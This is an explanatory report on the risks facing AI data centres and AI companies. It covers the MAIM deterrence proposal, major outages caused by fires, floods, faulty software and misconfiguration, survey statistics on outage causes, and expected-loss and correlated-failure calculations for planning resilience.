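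Hendrycks and colleagues start from the possibility of superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The first state to control it might be able to disarm or dominate its rivals. If that state lost control of it, everyone could be in danger. Rivals would have strong reasons to prevent either outcome. Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals could do so fairly easily, because advanced AI projects depend on large, visible data centres and on software that spies can penetrate. Each state would then have less reason to attempt a bid for dominance, because it would expect others to sabotage it.

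A state's sabotage of a rival's AI projects could escalate in steps. The state might begin with spying, then secretly corrupt training runs, then openly launch cyber-attacks on the power or cooling of the rival's data centres. Bombing the data centres would come later, if the earlier measures failed. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make these steps clear to one another in advance, build large data centres away from cities and allow some inspection, so that a rival does not attack over a misunderstanding. They present mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) partly as how powerful states would already behave and partly as something to strengthen.

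One objection to MAIM is that a state may not know when to act. It can photograph a new data centre but not the training methods used inside it, and there is no agreed point at which an ordinary AI project becomes a bid for dominance. If the state attacks too early, it provokes a crisis over a harmless product, and if it waits too long, its rival may already have succeeded. Defenders of MAIM can answer that deterrence has never required perfect knowledge, and that spies and inspectors could watch for specific signs, such as AI systems doing AI research with little human involvement. This only partly meets the objection, because companies already use AI heavily in their research and the shift towards less human involvement is gradual.

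Critics also doubt that sabotage would work for long enough. It does less lasting damage than a nuclear strike, because a company with copies of its weights and checkpoints can resume training elsewhere. Yandex's experience gives some support to both sides. The company restored its main services within about three weeks and says its supercomputers survived, but it could not use them during that time, and an attacker could strike again. A leading American or Chinese developer has far more chips at more sites, so stopping its work would require a much larger campaign than Ukraine's.

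The most serious danger is escalation. If China bombed an American data centre, or the reverse, the victim would have to decide whether to respond as it would to any other attack on its territory. A threat to do this may be hard to believe, because carrying it out could start a nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that states would usually begin with deniable cyber-attacks, and that a government which truly feared permanent domination might accept a great risk to prevent it. But a company may not be able to tell deniable sabotage from a fault in a training run, and a government that never recognises the sabotage cannot be deterred by it.

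The war in Ukraine shows that such restraint can be fragile. A pro-war Russian blogger quoted by The Kyiv Independent said that both sides had treated data centres as an informal red line until Russia crossed it. Russia attacked even though it had more to lose, because its data centres were more concentrated and Ukrainian drones could reach them. Its leaders may have misjudged Ukraine's ability to respond, or decided that the attack was worth the losses. The threat of retaliation against data centres failed to prevent the first strike, although this is not a direct test of MAIM because neither side was trying to stop the other from building superintelligence.

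Better protection could also weaken deterrence. After the October strikes, a Russian regional governor suggested putting data centres in disused open-pit mines. A state that expected its rival's data centres to become much harder to destroy in a few years might prefer to attack them now. The draft SL5 standard aims to protect advanced AI work from sabotage by the strongest states, but MAIM requires such sabotage to remain possible. Hendrycks and colleagues do want companies to protect their weights from criminals and terrorists. A company can do that while its data centre remains vulnerable to missiles, but many of the measures that keep out thieves would also keep out a foreign government's saboteurs.

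## Natural hazards and accidents

Moving a data centre into a disused mine might protect it from drones, but heavy rain could then flood it. Floods, fires and faulty updates also stop data centres in countries at peace. These hazards differ greatly in how far they reach and how much time they leave a company to prepare.

| Hazard | How far it usually reaches | Usual warning |
|---|---|---|
| Heatwave | A city or region | Several days |
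| Cooling breakdown | One building or part of it | Minutes |
| Storm or flood | A river valley, or several hundred kilometres of coast | Days for a hurricane, hours or less for a flash flood |
| Earthquake | Tens to hundreds of kilometres | Seconds at best |
| Solar storm | Large parts of a continent, or more | A day or so that it is coming, under an hour for its exact strength |
| Fire | One building, sometimes its neighbours | Minutes |
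| Equipment failure | One machine, sometimes a whole building | Often none |
| Faulty software change | Everywhere the company has installed it | Usually none |

### How each hazard stops a service

In hot weather, a data centre's cooling units have more heat to remove and more difficulty releasing it. When London reached 40 degrees in July 2022, Google and Oracle had cooling failures in data centres there and switched off some equipment to protect it. Cooling can also fail in cold weather. In November 2025 a maintenance mistake stopped the chillers at a site run by the data centre company CyrusOne. The outage lasted 11 hours and disrupted financial trading around the world, according to *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026), a study for Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres.

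Storms often cut power lines, which leaves a data centre dependent on its generators and their fuel. In October 2012 Hurricane Sandy flooded the basement of a Lower Manhattan building that housed a data centre. The generators were many floors above the water, but the fuel pumps were in the basement, so staff and customers carried diesel up 17 floors by hand. Forecasters had tracked the hurricane for days, which is enough time to fill fuel tanks and move work to another region, but not to rebuild a fuel system.

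An earthquake can topple equipment, burst cooling pipes and cut power and fibre at the same time. A very strong earthquake could do this in more than one of a region's availability zones.

Chip plants are more delicate than data centres. Their machines position patterns to within a few nanometres, and a tremor can ruin silicon wafers that have already spent weeks in production. After a strong earthquake in Taiwan in April 2024, TSMC had more than 70 per cent of its machines working again within ten hours and estimated its losses at about $92 million. But the 2011 earthquake in Japan stopped production at one of the chipmaker Renesas's main plants for nearly three months. A similar stoppage at TSMC would delay new AI chips for customers worldwide.

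Solar storms threaten data centres mainly through the electricity grid. A cloud of charged gas from the Sun disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and the changing field drives currents through long power lines. These currents can overheat transformers or cause safety equipment to disconnect them. In March 1989 a solar storm blacked out Quebec for about nine hours. A data centre with working generators could keep running through an outage of that length, but would have much more trouble if the storm destroyed large transformers. Engineers disagree about whether a severe storm would destroy many transformers or mainly cause shorter blackouts.

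Parts fail routinely at a large site, so operators keep spares. An outage is more likely when a backup fails just as the operator needs it. If the grid fails, batteries must take over immediately, generators must start, and a switch must connect the generators to the building. If each step works 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all three work only about 97 per cent of the time. Equipment shortages may be making failures more likely. Some owners have bought second-hand parts or used suppliers with no record in data centres, and Donnellan and colleagues say people in the industry blame these choices for several failures.

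A faulty software change can spread much further than any of these physical failures, because a company may install the same software on every continent. Companies therefore usually install a change in stages and watch for problems. This works only if the fault appears before the last stage.

### The fires in Strasbourg and Daejeon

Shortly after midnight on 10 March 2021, a fire broke out at the Strasbourg site of the French cloud company OVHcloud. It destroyed one data centre building and damaged another. Investigators traced the fire to rooms containing batteries and other power equipment but did not establish for certain what started it. More than 3.6 million websites went down, and many customers permanently lost their data because their backups were in the same building, according to DW's *Data centers* (2026). Firefighters controlled the fire within hours, but OVHcloud took weeks to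 restore service from the surviving buildings.

The fire at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon began at about 8.20 p.m. on 26 September 2025, when a lithium-ion battery exploded while workers were replacing the site's backup batteries. A damaged lithium-ion battery can heat the cells around it until they also catch fire. The Asia Business Daily's *Occurred While Power Was Being Cut Off for Battery Replacement* reports that firefighters could not use large amounts of water for fear of damaging government data, and that they controlled the fire after about 10 hours. W.Media's *South Korea DC fire spotlights need for battery safety, disaster recovery* gives 22 hours, which may refer to a different stage of the firefighting.

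The fire burnt 384 battery packs and took down 96 government systems. All the systems had backups except G-Drive, where officials stored their working files, according to TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way*. The government permanently lost 858 terabytes of data from G-Drive.

Officials also shut down systems that the fire had not reached, because the building had lost its cooling. By 23 October, nearly four weeks later, they had restored 450 of 709 affected services, and police had booked five people for professional negligence, according to W.Media's *South Korea DC fire* (2025).

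An AI company could protect its weights from such a loss fairly cheaply. The storage G-Drive used would hold more than 400 copies of a two-terabyte model. Customers' files and training data take up far more space, so a company may be more tempted not to keep a distant backup of them.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

No equipment burned or broke in Amazon's outage. Many AWS services keep records in DynamoDB, a database service that other computers find by looking up its address in the domain name system. Amazon often adds and removes machines behind that address, so software keeps the list of machines up to date. One program writes new versions of the list, and three copies of a second program, each in a different availability zone, put the latest version into use.

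On the night of 19 October, one of the three copies of the software was unusually slow. It checked that its list was newer than the one in use, but before it finished installing that list, another copy installed a much newer one. The slow copy then replaced the newer list with its own outdated one. The other copy, which was clearing away old versions, deleted the outdated list, and DynamoDB's main address in the Northern Virginia region no longer led to any servers. The software could not repair the empty entry, so engineers fixed it by hand, according to Amazon Web Services' *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)*.

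The engineers restored the address in just over two and a half hours, but the whole outage lasted about 14 and a half. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the system that manages Amazon's physical servers lost contact with many of them. It then tried to reconnect to so many that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this, but they eventually limited new work and restarted the management machines. Servers that customers had already started kept running, but many attempts to start new ones failed.

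The messaging app Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*. Amazon's account mentions no permanent loss of stored data like that in Strasbourg or Daejeon.

Availability zones offered no protection because the whole region relied on the same address. Amazon had put copies of the updating program in three zones for reliability, but two of them interfered with each other. Customers who also kept their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use it there, although updates to and from Northern Virginia arrived late. But the regions were not completely independent, and some customers had trouble signing in to manage services in other regions.

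### A hidden defect at Microsoft

Microsoft's AI assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, failed on 12 November 2026 along with other Microsoft services, including email and the workplace app Teams. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden Windows defect in the gateway servers that connect users to these services. Under heavy load, the defect made the servers stop responding.

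Microsoft had introduced the defect in July in a fix for the gateway servers, and the fix ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* reports that the company's load tests missed the problem because they mostly used less powerful machines, on which it was less severe. On 12 November, about 14 per cent of the gateway capacity was out of service, traffic from Teams had moved to these gateways about 15 hours earlier, and North American use was at its daily peak. Microsoft says its systems could normally have handled these three conditions at once.

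Losing 14 per cent of the servers gives each remaining server about 16 per cent more work, before any extra traffic from Teams. When some servers froze, Microsoft's software sent their users to others, which then froze too. At the worst point, more than 80 per cent were unresponsive. The remaining fifth would have needed to do five times their usual work to serve everyone.

Another mechanism should have contained the failure behind Microsoft's Outlook outage but did not work, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm*. Engineers also had to restart each affected server twice, before and after installing the repair. The disruption lasted nearly 24 hours, although Microsoft did not declare the incident over until early on 14 November, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened*. The company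 found no permanently lost business messages and ruled out a cyber-attack.

### The other outages of November 2026

The day after Microsoft's outage began, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted takeoffs across the United States. At about 3.30 p.m. Eastern time, communications had become unstable at 17 of the 22 FAA centres that control aircraft between airports, and traffic did not resume until 8.15 p.m., according to *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026). This was the longest such stoppage since the attacks of 11 September 2001.

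Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, told Congress that a technician installing a router at a site in Arkansas forced the installation through without realising that the fibre line was faulty. The forced installation flooded the network with messages, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. The technician's employer, L3Harris, instead blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. Cisco, which makes one of them, said they could work together if the contractor set them up properly, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*.

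United Airlines had a separate failure that delayed about 150 flights, and Apple's payment and storage services also went down, according to The Korea Times' *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated* (2026). On Monday 16 November, customers of several large banks could not reach their accounts online, and JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug. The next day, the National Security Agency's (NSA) internal network for classified information failed.

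Senior intelligence, homeland security and FBI officials told Congress on 18 November that they had found no sign of a cyber-attack or of any link between the outages. Some outside experts were unconvinced. Rajiv Garg, a business professor at Emory University, thought there had to be a connection and suggested careless use of AI as one possibility, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *FAA ground stop, bank outages spark concern despite White House denial*. He acknowledged he had seen no public evidence of a connection.

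A cluster of serious outages could plausibly be a coincidence. Suppose 20 serious outages happen worldwide each year, near the top of Uptime's estimate, and that they are independent. The chance that at least four fall in the same calendar week is about 3 per cent in any one year, but nearly 30 per cent over a decade. The lack of an independent investigation is a better reason to doubt that the outages were a coincidence than their timing is. The government board that used to review major cyber incidents has had no members since January 2025, so the affected organisations have largely investigated themselves, according to Hanson (2026), in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*.

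### How defence can cause an accident

The NSA's outage followed an effort to keep attackers out. On 21 October, the NSA and two other agencies told organisations to fix two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70 per cent of websites use, or to take their systems offline if they could not install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some NSA systems did not restart as expected after this work, according to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the disruption lasted three days.

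AI seems to have played an indirect part. CBS News reports that AI helped uncover the PHP flaws, and ASPI (2026), an Australian defence think tank, cites a CNN report that AI tools had helped researchers exploit them. But *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026), written during the outage, said it was still unknown whether AI or people had found the flaw.

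The possibility of an attack led the NSA to change its systems, and the change disrupted them, even if nobody tried to attack it. Urgent fixes are particularly risky because engineers have less time to test them, but waiting for full tests leaves a publicly known flaw open to attackers. Security software can cause the same kind of accident, as when a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. The Daejeon fire also began during battery work that was partly a safety measure, since staff had already moved some batteries to reduce the risk of fire.

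Ari Schwartz, a former White House cybersecurity official, believes that companies which use AI to find flaws sometimes fix them too quickly and break their own systems. FOX 5 DC's *Top security officials face tough questions over widespread tech outages* notes that nobody has shown this caused every outage that week. His explanation does not fit the two largest, because Microsoft had installed its faulty fix in July, before the PHP warning, and the flight stoppage began with a router installation. Still, Clayton said the rate of patching was increasing, according to The Straits Times' *‘Malicious’ activity not behind US tech outages, say security officials*. If AI keeps finding flaws faster than engineers can test the fixes, accidents like the NSA's will probably become more common.

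### Failures at large AI sites

Donnellan and colleagues warn that the industry does not yet understand well how often or why large AI sites fail. Most of these sites are new, and their designs vary widely. Some companies built training centres quickly, with little backup equipment, in the style of cryptocurrency mines. More recent sites tend to have better protection, including enough spare equipment for staff to repair any one part without a shutdown.

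AI chips use a great deal of power in a small space. A cabinet of ordinary servers might use 10 kilowatts, while one of Nvidia's recent AI cabinets uses about 120. If the cooling stopped and 100 litres of water had to absorb all the heat from one cabinet, the water would warm by 20°C in about 14 minutes for the ordinary servers and 70 seconds for the AI chips. Operators of AI sites therefore have much less time to start a spare pump before the chips slow down or switch off.

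Training also causes sudden swings in power use, because thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then pause together to exchange results or save their work. Meta reported in 2024 that such pauses while training its Llama 3 model could change a site's power use by tens of megawatts almost instantly. These swings strain power equipment, and engineers can reduce the strain with batteries or by running dummy calculations on idle chips.

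Chip failures interrupt training even when nothing is wrong with the building. Over 54 days, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions to a Llama 3 training run on about 16,000 chips, or about one every three hours. At the same interruption rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every 30 minutes. A company that saved its progress only every two hours would rarely reach the next save before an interruption.

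Saving checkpoints more often reduces the work lost in each failure but takes more time. Let *C* be the time needed to save a checkpoint, *T* the time between checkpoints and *M* the average time between failures. The share of time lost is then roughly *C/T + T/(2M)*, which is lowest when *T* = √(2*CM*). Suppose saving takes one minute and stops all other work. With a failure every three hours, the company should save about every 19 minutes and would lose about a tenth of its time. With a failure every 30 minutes, it should save about every eight minutes and would lose about a quarter. Restarting would add to these losses, but companies can reduce them by saving in the background and replacing faulty chips quickly.

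A power or cooling failure can stop all the chips at once and may damage some of them. Donnellan and colleagues point out that the lost work could be expensive even if no customer notices the failure.

Large sites can also endanger the grid that supplies them. In July 2024 a fault on a power line in Northern Virginia led about 60 data centres to switch to backup power almost at once. Demand fell by about 1,500 megawatts, and grid operators had to reduce generation quickly to keep the voltage from rising too far. Each data centre was protecting its own equipment, but if enough large sites did this together, they could cause a wider blackout. Some companies are now building their own power plants for AI sites, which makes the sites less dependent on the grid. Donnellan and colleagues think it is too early to tell how reliable these plants will be, especially when data centre owners run them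 instead of power companies.

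## How likely and how damaging each threat is

Power faults cause more serious data centre outages than anything else, and far more than attackers do, according to surveys of data centre operators. These surveys provide some of the best figures for comparing threats, but they mostly cover ordinary sites and count outages, not thefts. An AI company also has to consider rare events that could do more damage than many years of ordinary faults.

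### What data centre operators report

In a 2025 survey of 754 data centre operators, half said their organisation had experienced an impactful outage in the past three years, down from 74 per cent in 2020. If the risk were the same every year, that would be about a one-in-five chance per year. Most of these outages did little harm. Donnellan and colleagues report that nearly three-quarters of the operators affected put their worst outage in the two mildest of five grades, and 10 per cent called it serious or severe. That means about one organisation in 20 had a serious or severe outage in three years, or roughly one in 60 each year.

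Power was the main cause of 45 per cent of operators' latest impactful outages, and no other cause accounted for more than 14 per cent. Information security was among these smaller causes, although its share had grown. That category also includes failed updates and badly configured access controls, so attackers caused only part of its share.

A separate survey in early 2026 asked 122 people to name up to three common causes of major network outages at their organisations. Only 9 per cent named cyber-attacks and 5 per cent named weather, while 41 per cent named mistakes in configuring or changing the network. For outages of software and computer systems, 15 per cent of 74 people named cyber-attacks. Because these are percentages of people rather than outages, they give only a rough idea of how often each cause occurs.

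Of the latest major outages, 57 per cent cost more than $100,000 and one in five cost more than $1 million, counting lost business and damage to the operator's reputation. An AI company with billions of dollars in revenue could lose $1 million within minutes.

The samples are small. The figure for power comes from 96 outages, so its margin of error is about ten percentage points. The figure was 54 per cent a year earlier, and chance alone could explain the fall. The cost figures come from 94 outages, of which only about 19 cost more than $1 million. Most large AI sites are too new to appear in the results. The surveys are good evidence that power and configuration faults are more common than attacks, but they don't reliably show how often a new AI site will fail.

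Donnellan and colleagues also collect press and public reports of outages, and found 122 for 2025. They expect 10 to 20 serious or severe outages worldwide in a typical year, but their percentages for 2025 imply about 41. Journalists notice a failure at a famous company more readily than one at an obscure supplier. The collection also leaves out most security breaches that don't stop a service completely, so the theft of a model would probably not appear in it.

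### Attacks, weather and faults in Europe

European telecoms companies must report major incidents to their national regulators, so the resulting data are more complete than those from a voluntary survey. Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins (2025), in *Telecom Security Incidents 2024*, analysed 188 incidents from 26 EU countries and two of their neighbours. They measured damage in user-hours, the number of people affected multiplied by the hours of service they lost.

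| Cause | Incidents in 2024 | User-hours lost in 2024 | Average per incident | User-hours lost in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | 113 | 548 million | 4.8 million | 3,439 million |
| Human error | 35 | 402 million | 11.5 million | 181 million |
| Natural hazards | 25 | 605 million | 24.2 million | 72 million |
| Malicious actions | 15 | 184 million | 12.3 million | 214 million |

Malicious actions caused 8 per cent of the incidents in 2024 and about 11 per cent of the lost user-hours. System failures and human error together caused nearly four-fifths of the incidents and more than half of the lost user-hours. Natural hazards were less common but did the most damage per incident, mainly through floods and high winds.

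The order of threats can change completely from one year to the next. Natural hazards caused the smallest losses in 2023 and the largest in 2024. System failures caused six times as much loss in 2023 as in 2024, and faulty software changes accounted for most of that year's losses. A company that plans its spending around one year's figures could easily prepare for the wrong threat.

Malicious actions made up 6 per cent of the 1,930 incidents that regulators reported between 2012 and 2024. Nearly half of these malicious actions were denial-of-service attacks, but arson did the most damage in 2024. Three fires caused the loss of 93 million user-hours, half of the total for malicious actions that year. The losses were probably so large because burnt equipment takes a long time to replace.

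Telecoms networks differ from AI services in ways that affect these figures. Phone companies have masts and cables all over a country, so a large storm will nearly always damage some of them. An AI company with a few large sites may escape the storm, but could lose much more if the storm hits one. Almost all the reports also concern interruptions to service, so secretly copying a phone company's customer records would hardly affect the totals.

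The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also publishes figures for all the sectors that must report incidents, including banking, health and public administration. Malicious actions appear much more common in this wider group. In 2025 they played a part in 941 incidents, compared with 447 for system failures. But the malicious incidents led to the loss of about 22 million user-hours, compared with 187 million for the system failures, or about 18 times as many per system failure as per malicious incident. Many attackers presumably stole data or failed to do any damage, which would not add to the lost user-hours.

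These wider figures are less reliable than the telecoms figures. One incident can count under several causes. The number of malicious incidents doubled between 2024 and 2025, but some of the increase may reflect more reporting, because new EU reporting rules replaced the old telecoms rules in October 2024. The data also contain obvious errors, such as an average duration of nearly 13 years for the 106 system failures recorded for 2019.

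Even without such errors, a few very large incidents could determine the ranking. In 2022, malicious incidents caused the loss of about 13 billion user-hours, more than system failures did that year and nearly 600 times as many as malicious incidents did in 2025. Several years of low losses are therefore weak evidence that attacks do little damage.

### Attacks among the worst outages

Attackers cause a larger share of the worst outages than of ordinary ones. Of the ten major outages from 2025 that Donnellan and colleagues list, software, network or configuration errors caused four, ransomware three, fires two and a cooling failure one. They chose these as examples, not as a random sample, but three out of ten is still far more than surveys of ordinary outages would suggest.

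Two of the ransomware attacks also caused much longer outages than most technical faults do. The retailer Marks & Spencer could not sell online for 46 days and lost an estimated £300 million in sales. The carmaker Jaguar shut down its manufacturing and dealership systems for five weeks, at an estimated cost of £1.9 billion, which probably includes some of the harm to its suppliers. The cooling failure at CyrusOne lasted 11 hours, so the Marks & Spencer outage was about 100 times as long. Even if attacks like that were 100 times rarer than 11-hour faults, they would cause about as many hours of outage in the long run.

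An AI company might recover faster than a carmaker, because it has no assembly lines to restart or parts deliveries to reorganise. But it might have more trouble working out whether the attacker had altered its models. Operators report that cyber incidents are becoming more expensive. In Uptime Institute's *Data Center Security Survey 2025* of more than 980 respondents, some put the cost of their most damaging incident above $50 million for the first time.

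### Expected annual loss

A company can compare a common, cheap event with a rare, expensive one by calculating the expected annual loss from each, which is the event's yearly probability multiplied by the damage it would cause. For events that usually happen several times a year, the company uses the average number per year instead of the probability. Adding up the results gives the company's total expected annual loss.

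For a deliberate attack, the probability has two parts:

*chance of a successful attack = chance of an attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds*

In a made-up example, if there is a 20 per cent chance that someone will try to wipe a company's servers in a given year, and a 5 per cent chance that the attempt will succeed, the risk of a successful attack that year is 1 per cent. Better defences reduce the chance that an attempt succeeds. The chance of an attempt depends mainly on the attackers' motives and on what other targets they have, so two companies with identical defences can face very different risks.

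The chance of success also affects how many attackers try, because those who learn that a company is hard to break into may not bother. Insiders with legitimate access may succeed close to 100 per cent of the time, so the estimate for them depends almost entirely on how many try, which nobody has measured well.

Suppose an AI company earns $40 billion a year, or about $110 million a day. Ten times a year, a fault stops its whole service for three hours. Each year it also has a 1 per cent chance of losing a third of its capacity for 90 days, for example through a fire, a data-wiping cyber-attack or an air strike. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that revenue falls in proportion to the service lost.

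| Event | Average number a year | Damage each time | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-hour fault | 10 | $13.7 million | $137 million |
| Loss of a third of capacity for 90 days | 0.01 | $3.3 billion | $33 million |

Averaged over time, the short faults cost about four times as much as the big loss, but a single big loss does as much damage as 24 years of short faults. The company should therefore start with the faults if it wants to reduce its average costs, or with the big loss if it wants to make sure it survives.

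Small changes in the inputs can also reverse the order of the averages. The big loss would cost as much on average as the faults if its yearly chance were slightly more than 4 per cent instead of 1 per cent. The company could not tell from its own experience which probability was right, since even at 4 per cent it would probably go ten years without such a loss.

The damage figures are uncertain too. A three-hour fault probably costs less than the table suggests, because most subscribers have already paid for the month and many businesses can send their requests later. If the company kept 80 per cent of the revenue it appeared to lose, the faults would cost $27 million a year, less than the expected annual cost of the 90-day loss. The 90-day loss could cost more than $3.3 billion, because customers who switched to a rival might not come back. If their departure reduced revenue by another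 5 per cent for a year, the damage would rise to $5.3 billion and the expected annual loss to $53 million.

The company can pay for the short faults out of its ordinary income. The big loss would take about 8 per cent of a year's revenue, possibly while the company was repaying loans for its data centres, and has nearly a 10 per cent chance of happening at least once in ten years. Companies buy insurance against losses like this even though they expect to pay more in premiums than they get back. According to Donnellan and colleagues, 18 per cent of 348 organisations insure against outages at their cloud providers. The share has been rising gradually.

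### Losses that downtime does not measure

Copying a model's weights does not interrupt the service, so a calculation based on downtime leaves out the damage from this kind of theft. The company could estimate its lost sales instead. If the theft cost the company in the example 2 per cent of its revenue for a year, the damage would be $800 million. With a 4 per cent yearly chance of theft, the expected annual loss would be $32 million, about the same as for the 90-day loss.

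These two percentages are little more than guesses. The lost sales would depend on whether the thief sold access to the model, whether customers would trust the thief, and how soon the company released a better model. The cost of training the stolen model is not a good estimate of the loss, because the company can still use the model. Nobody can estimate the probability from past thefts, since there are few public cases and a skilled thief would try to leave no trace.

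A company's expected annual loss includes harm to outsiders from a stolen model only if a court or regulator makes the company pay for it. A finance director might therefore reasonably rank the theft of a model's weights below a long outage, and a government might rank it above.

The same applies to stolen personal data. The thieves who broke into Fireworks AI may have caused Uber's drivers worry and lost time and money, but neither company's accounts include these harms. Violence is even harder to fit into the calculation, because a successful attack on a chief executive would be serious even though the company might lose little revenue.

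### When several sites fail together

Expected annual loss also requires an assumption about whether bad events happen separately. Suppose a company has six sites, each with a 1 per cent chance of being out of action for months in any given year. If the sites fail independently, the chance of losing exactly *k* of them in a year is

*C*(6, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(6 − *k*)

where *C*(6, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* sites out of six.

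| Sites lost in one year | How often this happens |
|---|---|
| At least one | About once in 17 years |
| At least two | About once in 700 years |
| At least three | About once in 50,000 years |

Yandex lost three of its six sites within four days in October 2026. A planner who believed this table would not spend money preparing for such a loss. The three losses were connected, because the same enemy chose all three targets and had drones that could reach them.

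A small chance of such a campaign makes losing several sites much more likely. Suppose there is a 0.5 per cent chance each year of a war in which the enemy has a 50 per cent chance of destroying each site. Suppose also that each site's other risks add up to 0.75 per cent, which keeps its total risk at about 1 per cent. The company now loses three or more sites about once in 300 years, more than 150 times as often as before, although the risk to each site is unchanged.

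The average number of sites lost is about 0.06 a year with or without the risk of war, so the expected annual loss would also be the same if every lost site cost the same amount. But companies keep some spare capacity, so the first loss does much less harm than the second or third. If that capacity can replace one lost site, the average shortage is about seven times as large with the risk of war as without it.

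Not every attack can reach several sites at once. An arsonist working alone would struggle to burn down data centres in Iowa, Sweden and Japan on the same night, but a stolen administrator's password or a faulty update like Microsoft's could affect all three. A company therefore has to consider which passwords, software, power lines and enemies its sites have in common.

### Threats that have not happened yet

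A few years without a known ransomware or wiping attack that stopped a major AI provider are weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose ten providers have each operated for four years without one. If the yearly risk to each company is *p* and the attacks are independent, the chance of seeing no attacks in that time is (1 − *p*)^40. Even if *p* were 7 per cent, that chance would be about 5 per cent.

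The clean record therefore makes a yearly risk much above 7 per cent unlikely, but it is consistent with both 5 per cent and 0.1 per cent, so the company would not know whether this was its most expensive threat or one of its cheapest. If the attack did $3.3 billion of damage, as in the example above, the expected annual loss would be $165 million at 5 per cent and $3.3 million at 0.1 per cent.

Some attackers may already have access and be waiting for a reason to use it. The American Security Project describes Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-linked hacking group that breaks into American energy, water, transport and communications networks. In February 2024 CISA reported that China had kept its access to such networks for at least five years so that it could disrupt them in a conflict over Taiwan. The FBI identified about 200 organisations that the group had compromised, including a small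 electricity and water company in Massachusetts where the intruders spent ten months.

Volt Typhoon's intrusions would not appear in a survey of outages, because nothing stopped working. Data centres depend on the kinds of companies the group entered. If a war over Taiwan began, the risk to data centres' power and water supplies could rise within days and at many sites at once, so averages from peaceful years would be almost useless for estimating it.

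Scientists have much longer records of natural hazards, which makes it easier to estimate how often a river floods or a fault produces a strong earthquake. An analysis of 97 data centre markets, cited by the American Security Project, found that 79 per cent face acute risks from flooding, wind, wildfire or other climate hazards. But a well-built site in one of these markets could run for decades without a weather-related outage.

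### What data centre professionals fear

Data centre operators worry more about attackers than the causes of past outages would suggest. In a 2026 survey by AFCOM, an association for data centre professionals, 61 per cent of respondents named human threats, internal or external, as a main concern, and 58 per cent named ransomware. Human threats came top for the first time in ten years, according to *The New Front Line* (Kleyman, 2026).

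The American Security Project cites the same 61 per cent as the share of professionals who see "physical security" as a leading threat. This is misleading, because the human threats in AFCOM's survey come from inside or outside the company and could include an engineer copying files at her desk or a fraudster working remotely, so the result doesn't show that most professionals expect bombs or break-ins.

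The gap between 61 and 58 per cent is also so small that chance could easily produce it in a survey of, say, 300 people. The change over several years is larger. In 2024, 40 per cent of respondents named human threats, and in 2025, 57 per cent did, according to a press release on Business Wire. Concern about denial-of-service attacks rose from 25 to 47 per cent over the same period. Most of the increase therefore came before the strikes on Amazon in March 2026 and the attacks in Indianapolis and San Francisco that April.

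Ransomware was the most common answer in 2025, followed by human threats, long-term intrusions by skilled attackers, denial of service, and the theft or loss of data. Power failure, the leading cause of serious outages, was not in the top five. The question asked about security and infrastructure threats, which may have led people to think of attackers. Respondents could also name several concerns, so the percentages don't measure how likely they thought each one was.

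Their fears may still be reasonable, because damage matters as well as frequency, and the ransomware attacks of 2025 did far more damage than a typical power fault. Theft also causes real losses that outage statistics don't record. An operator with well-tested generators may have good reason to worry more about intruders than about power cuts.

Operators' precautions do not fully match these fears. In AFCOM's survey, 84 per cent had changed their physical security requirements in the past one to two years, mostly by adding surveillance, vetting contractors more strictly or strengthening their perimeters. But fewer than half of data centre operators have a dedicated cybersecurity team, according to the Uptime Institute.

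Suppliers may also be getting too little attention. Donnellan and colleagues found that only 39 per cent of 310 organisations included wider third-party risks in their assessments, while 83 per cent included their own data centre operations. Yet third-party failures played a part in about a third of the European telecoms incidents that Naydenov and colleagues studied, and the break-ins of autumn 2026 spread through suppliers.

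### The threats side by side

The table compares the threats using the best-documented cases. Where no AI company has had a serious case, it uses one from another industry. The last column rates the evidence on both damage and likelihood, because a well-documented disaster may be a poor guide to how often such disasters happen.

| Threat | Frequency | Usual damage | Worst seen | Recoverability | Strength of evidence |
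|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials and supplier break-ins | Common; 15 companies in the wave of autumn 2026 | Fraudulent charges and exposed data | About $1 million in charges at some organisations; nearly 150,000 Uber drivers' details | Quick for keys, impossible for leaked data | Good on individual cases, weak on the overall rate |
| Theft of model weights | One or two known leaks of leading models by 2024 | Unclear; lost sales and possible misuse | Leaks of models from Meta and perhaps Mistral | None once copies spread | Weak, since victims may not notice |
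| Distillation | Frequent in 2026, according to American developers | Cheaper competition; size unknown | More than 151 million exchanges allegedly linked to Alibaba | Companies can block accounts but not recover answers | Moderate on scale, weak on commercial harm |
| Denial of service | Constant attempts; long outages are rare | Minutes or hours of poor service | Several days of disruption at DeepSeek | Nearly complete | Good on attempts, weaker on AI companies |
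| Ransomware and wiping | No widely known stoppage of a major AI provider | Days or weeks in other industries | £1.9 billion and five weeks at Jaguar | Good with isolated backups, but slow | Good in other industries, weak for AI |
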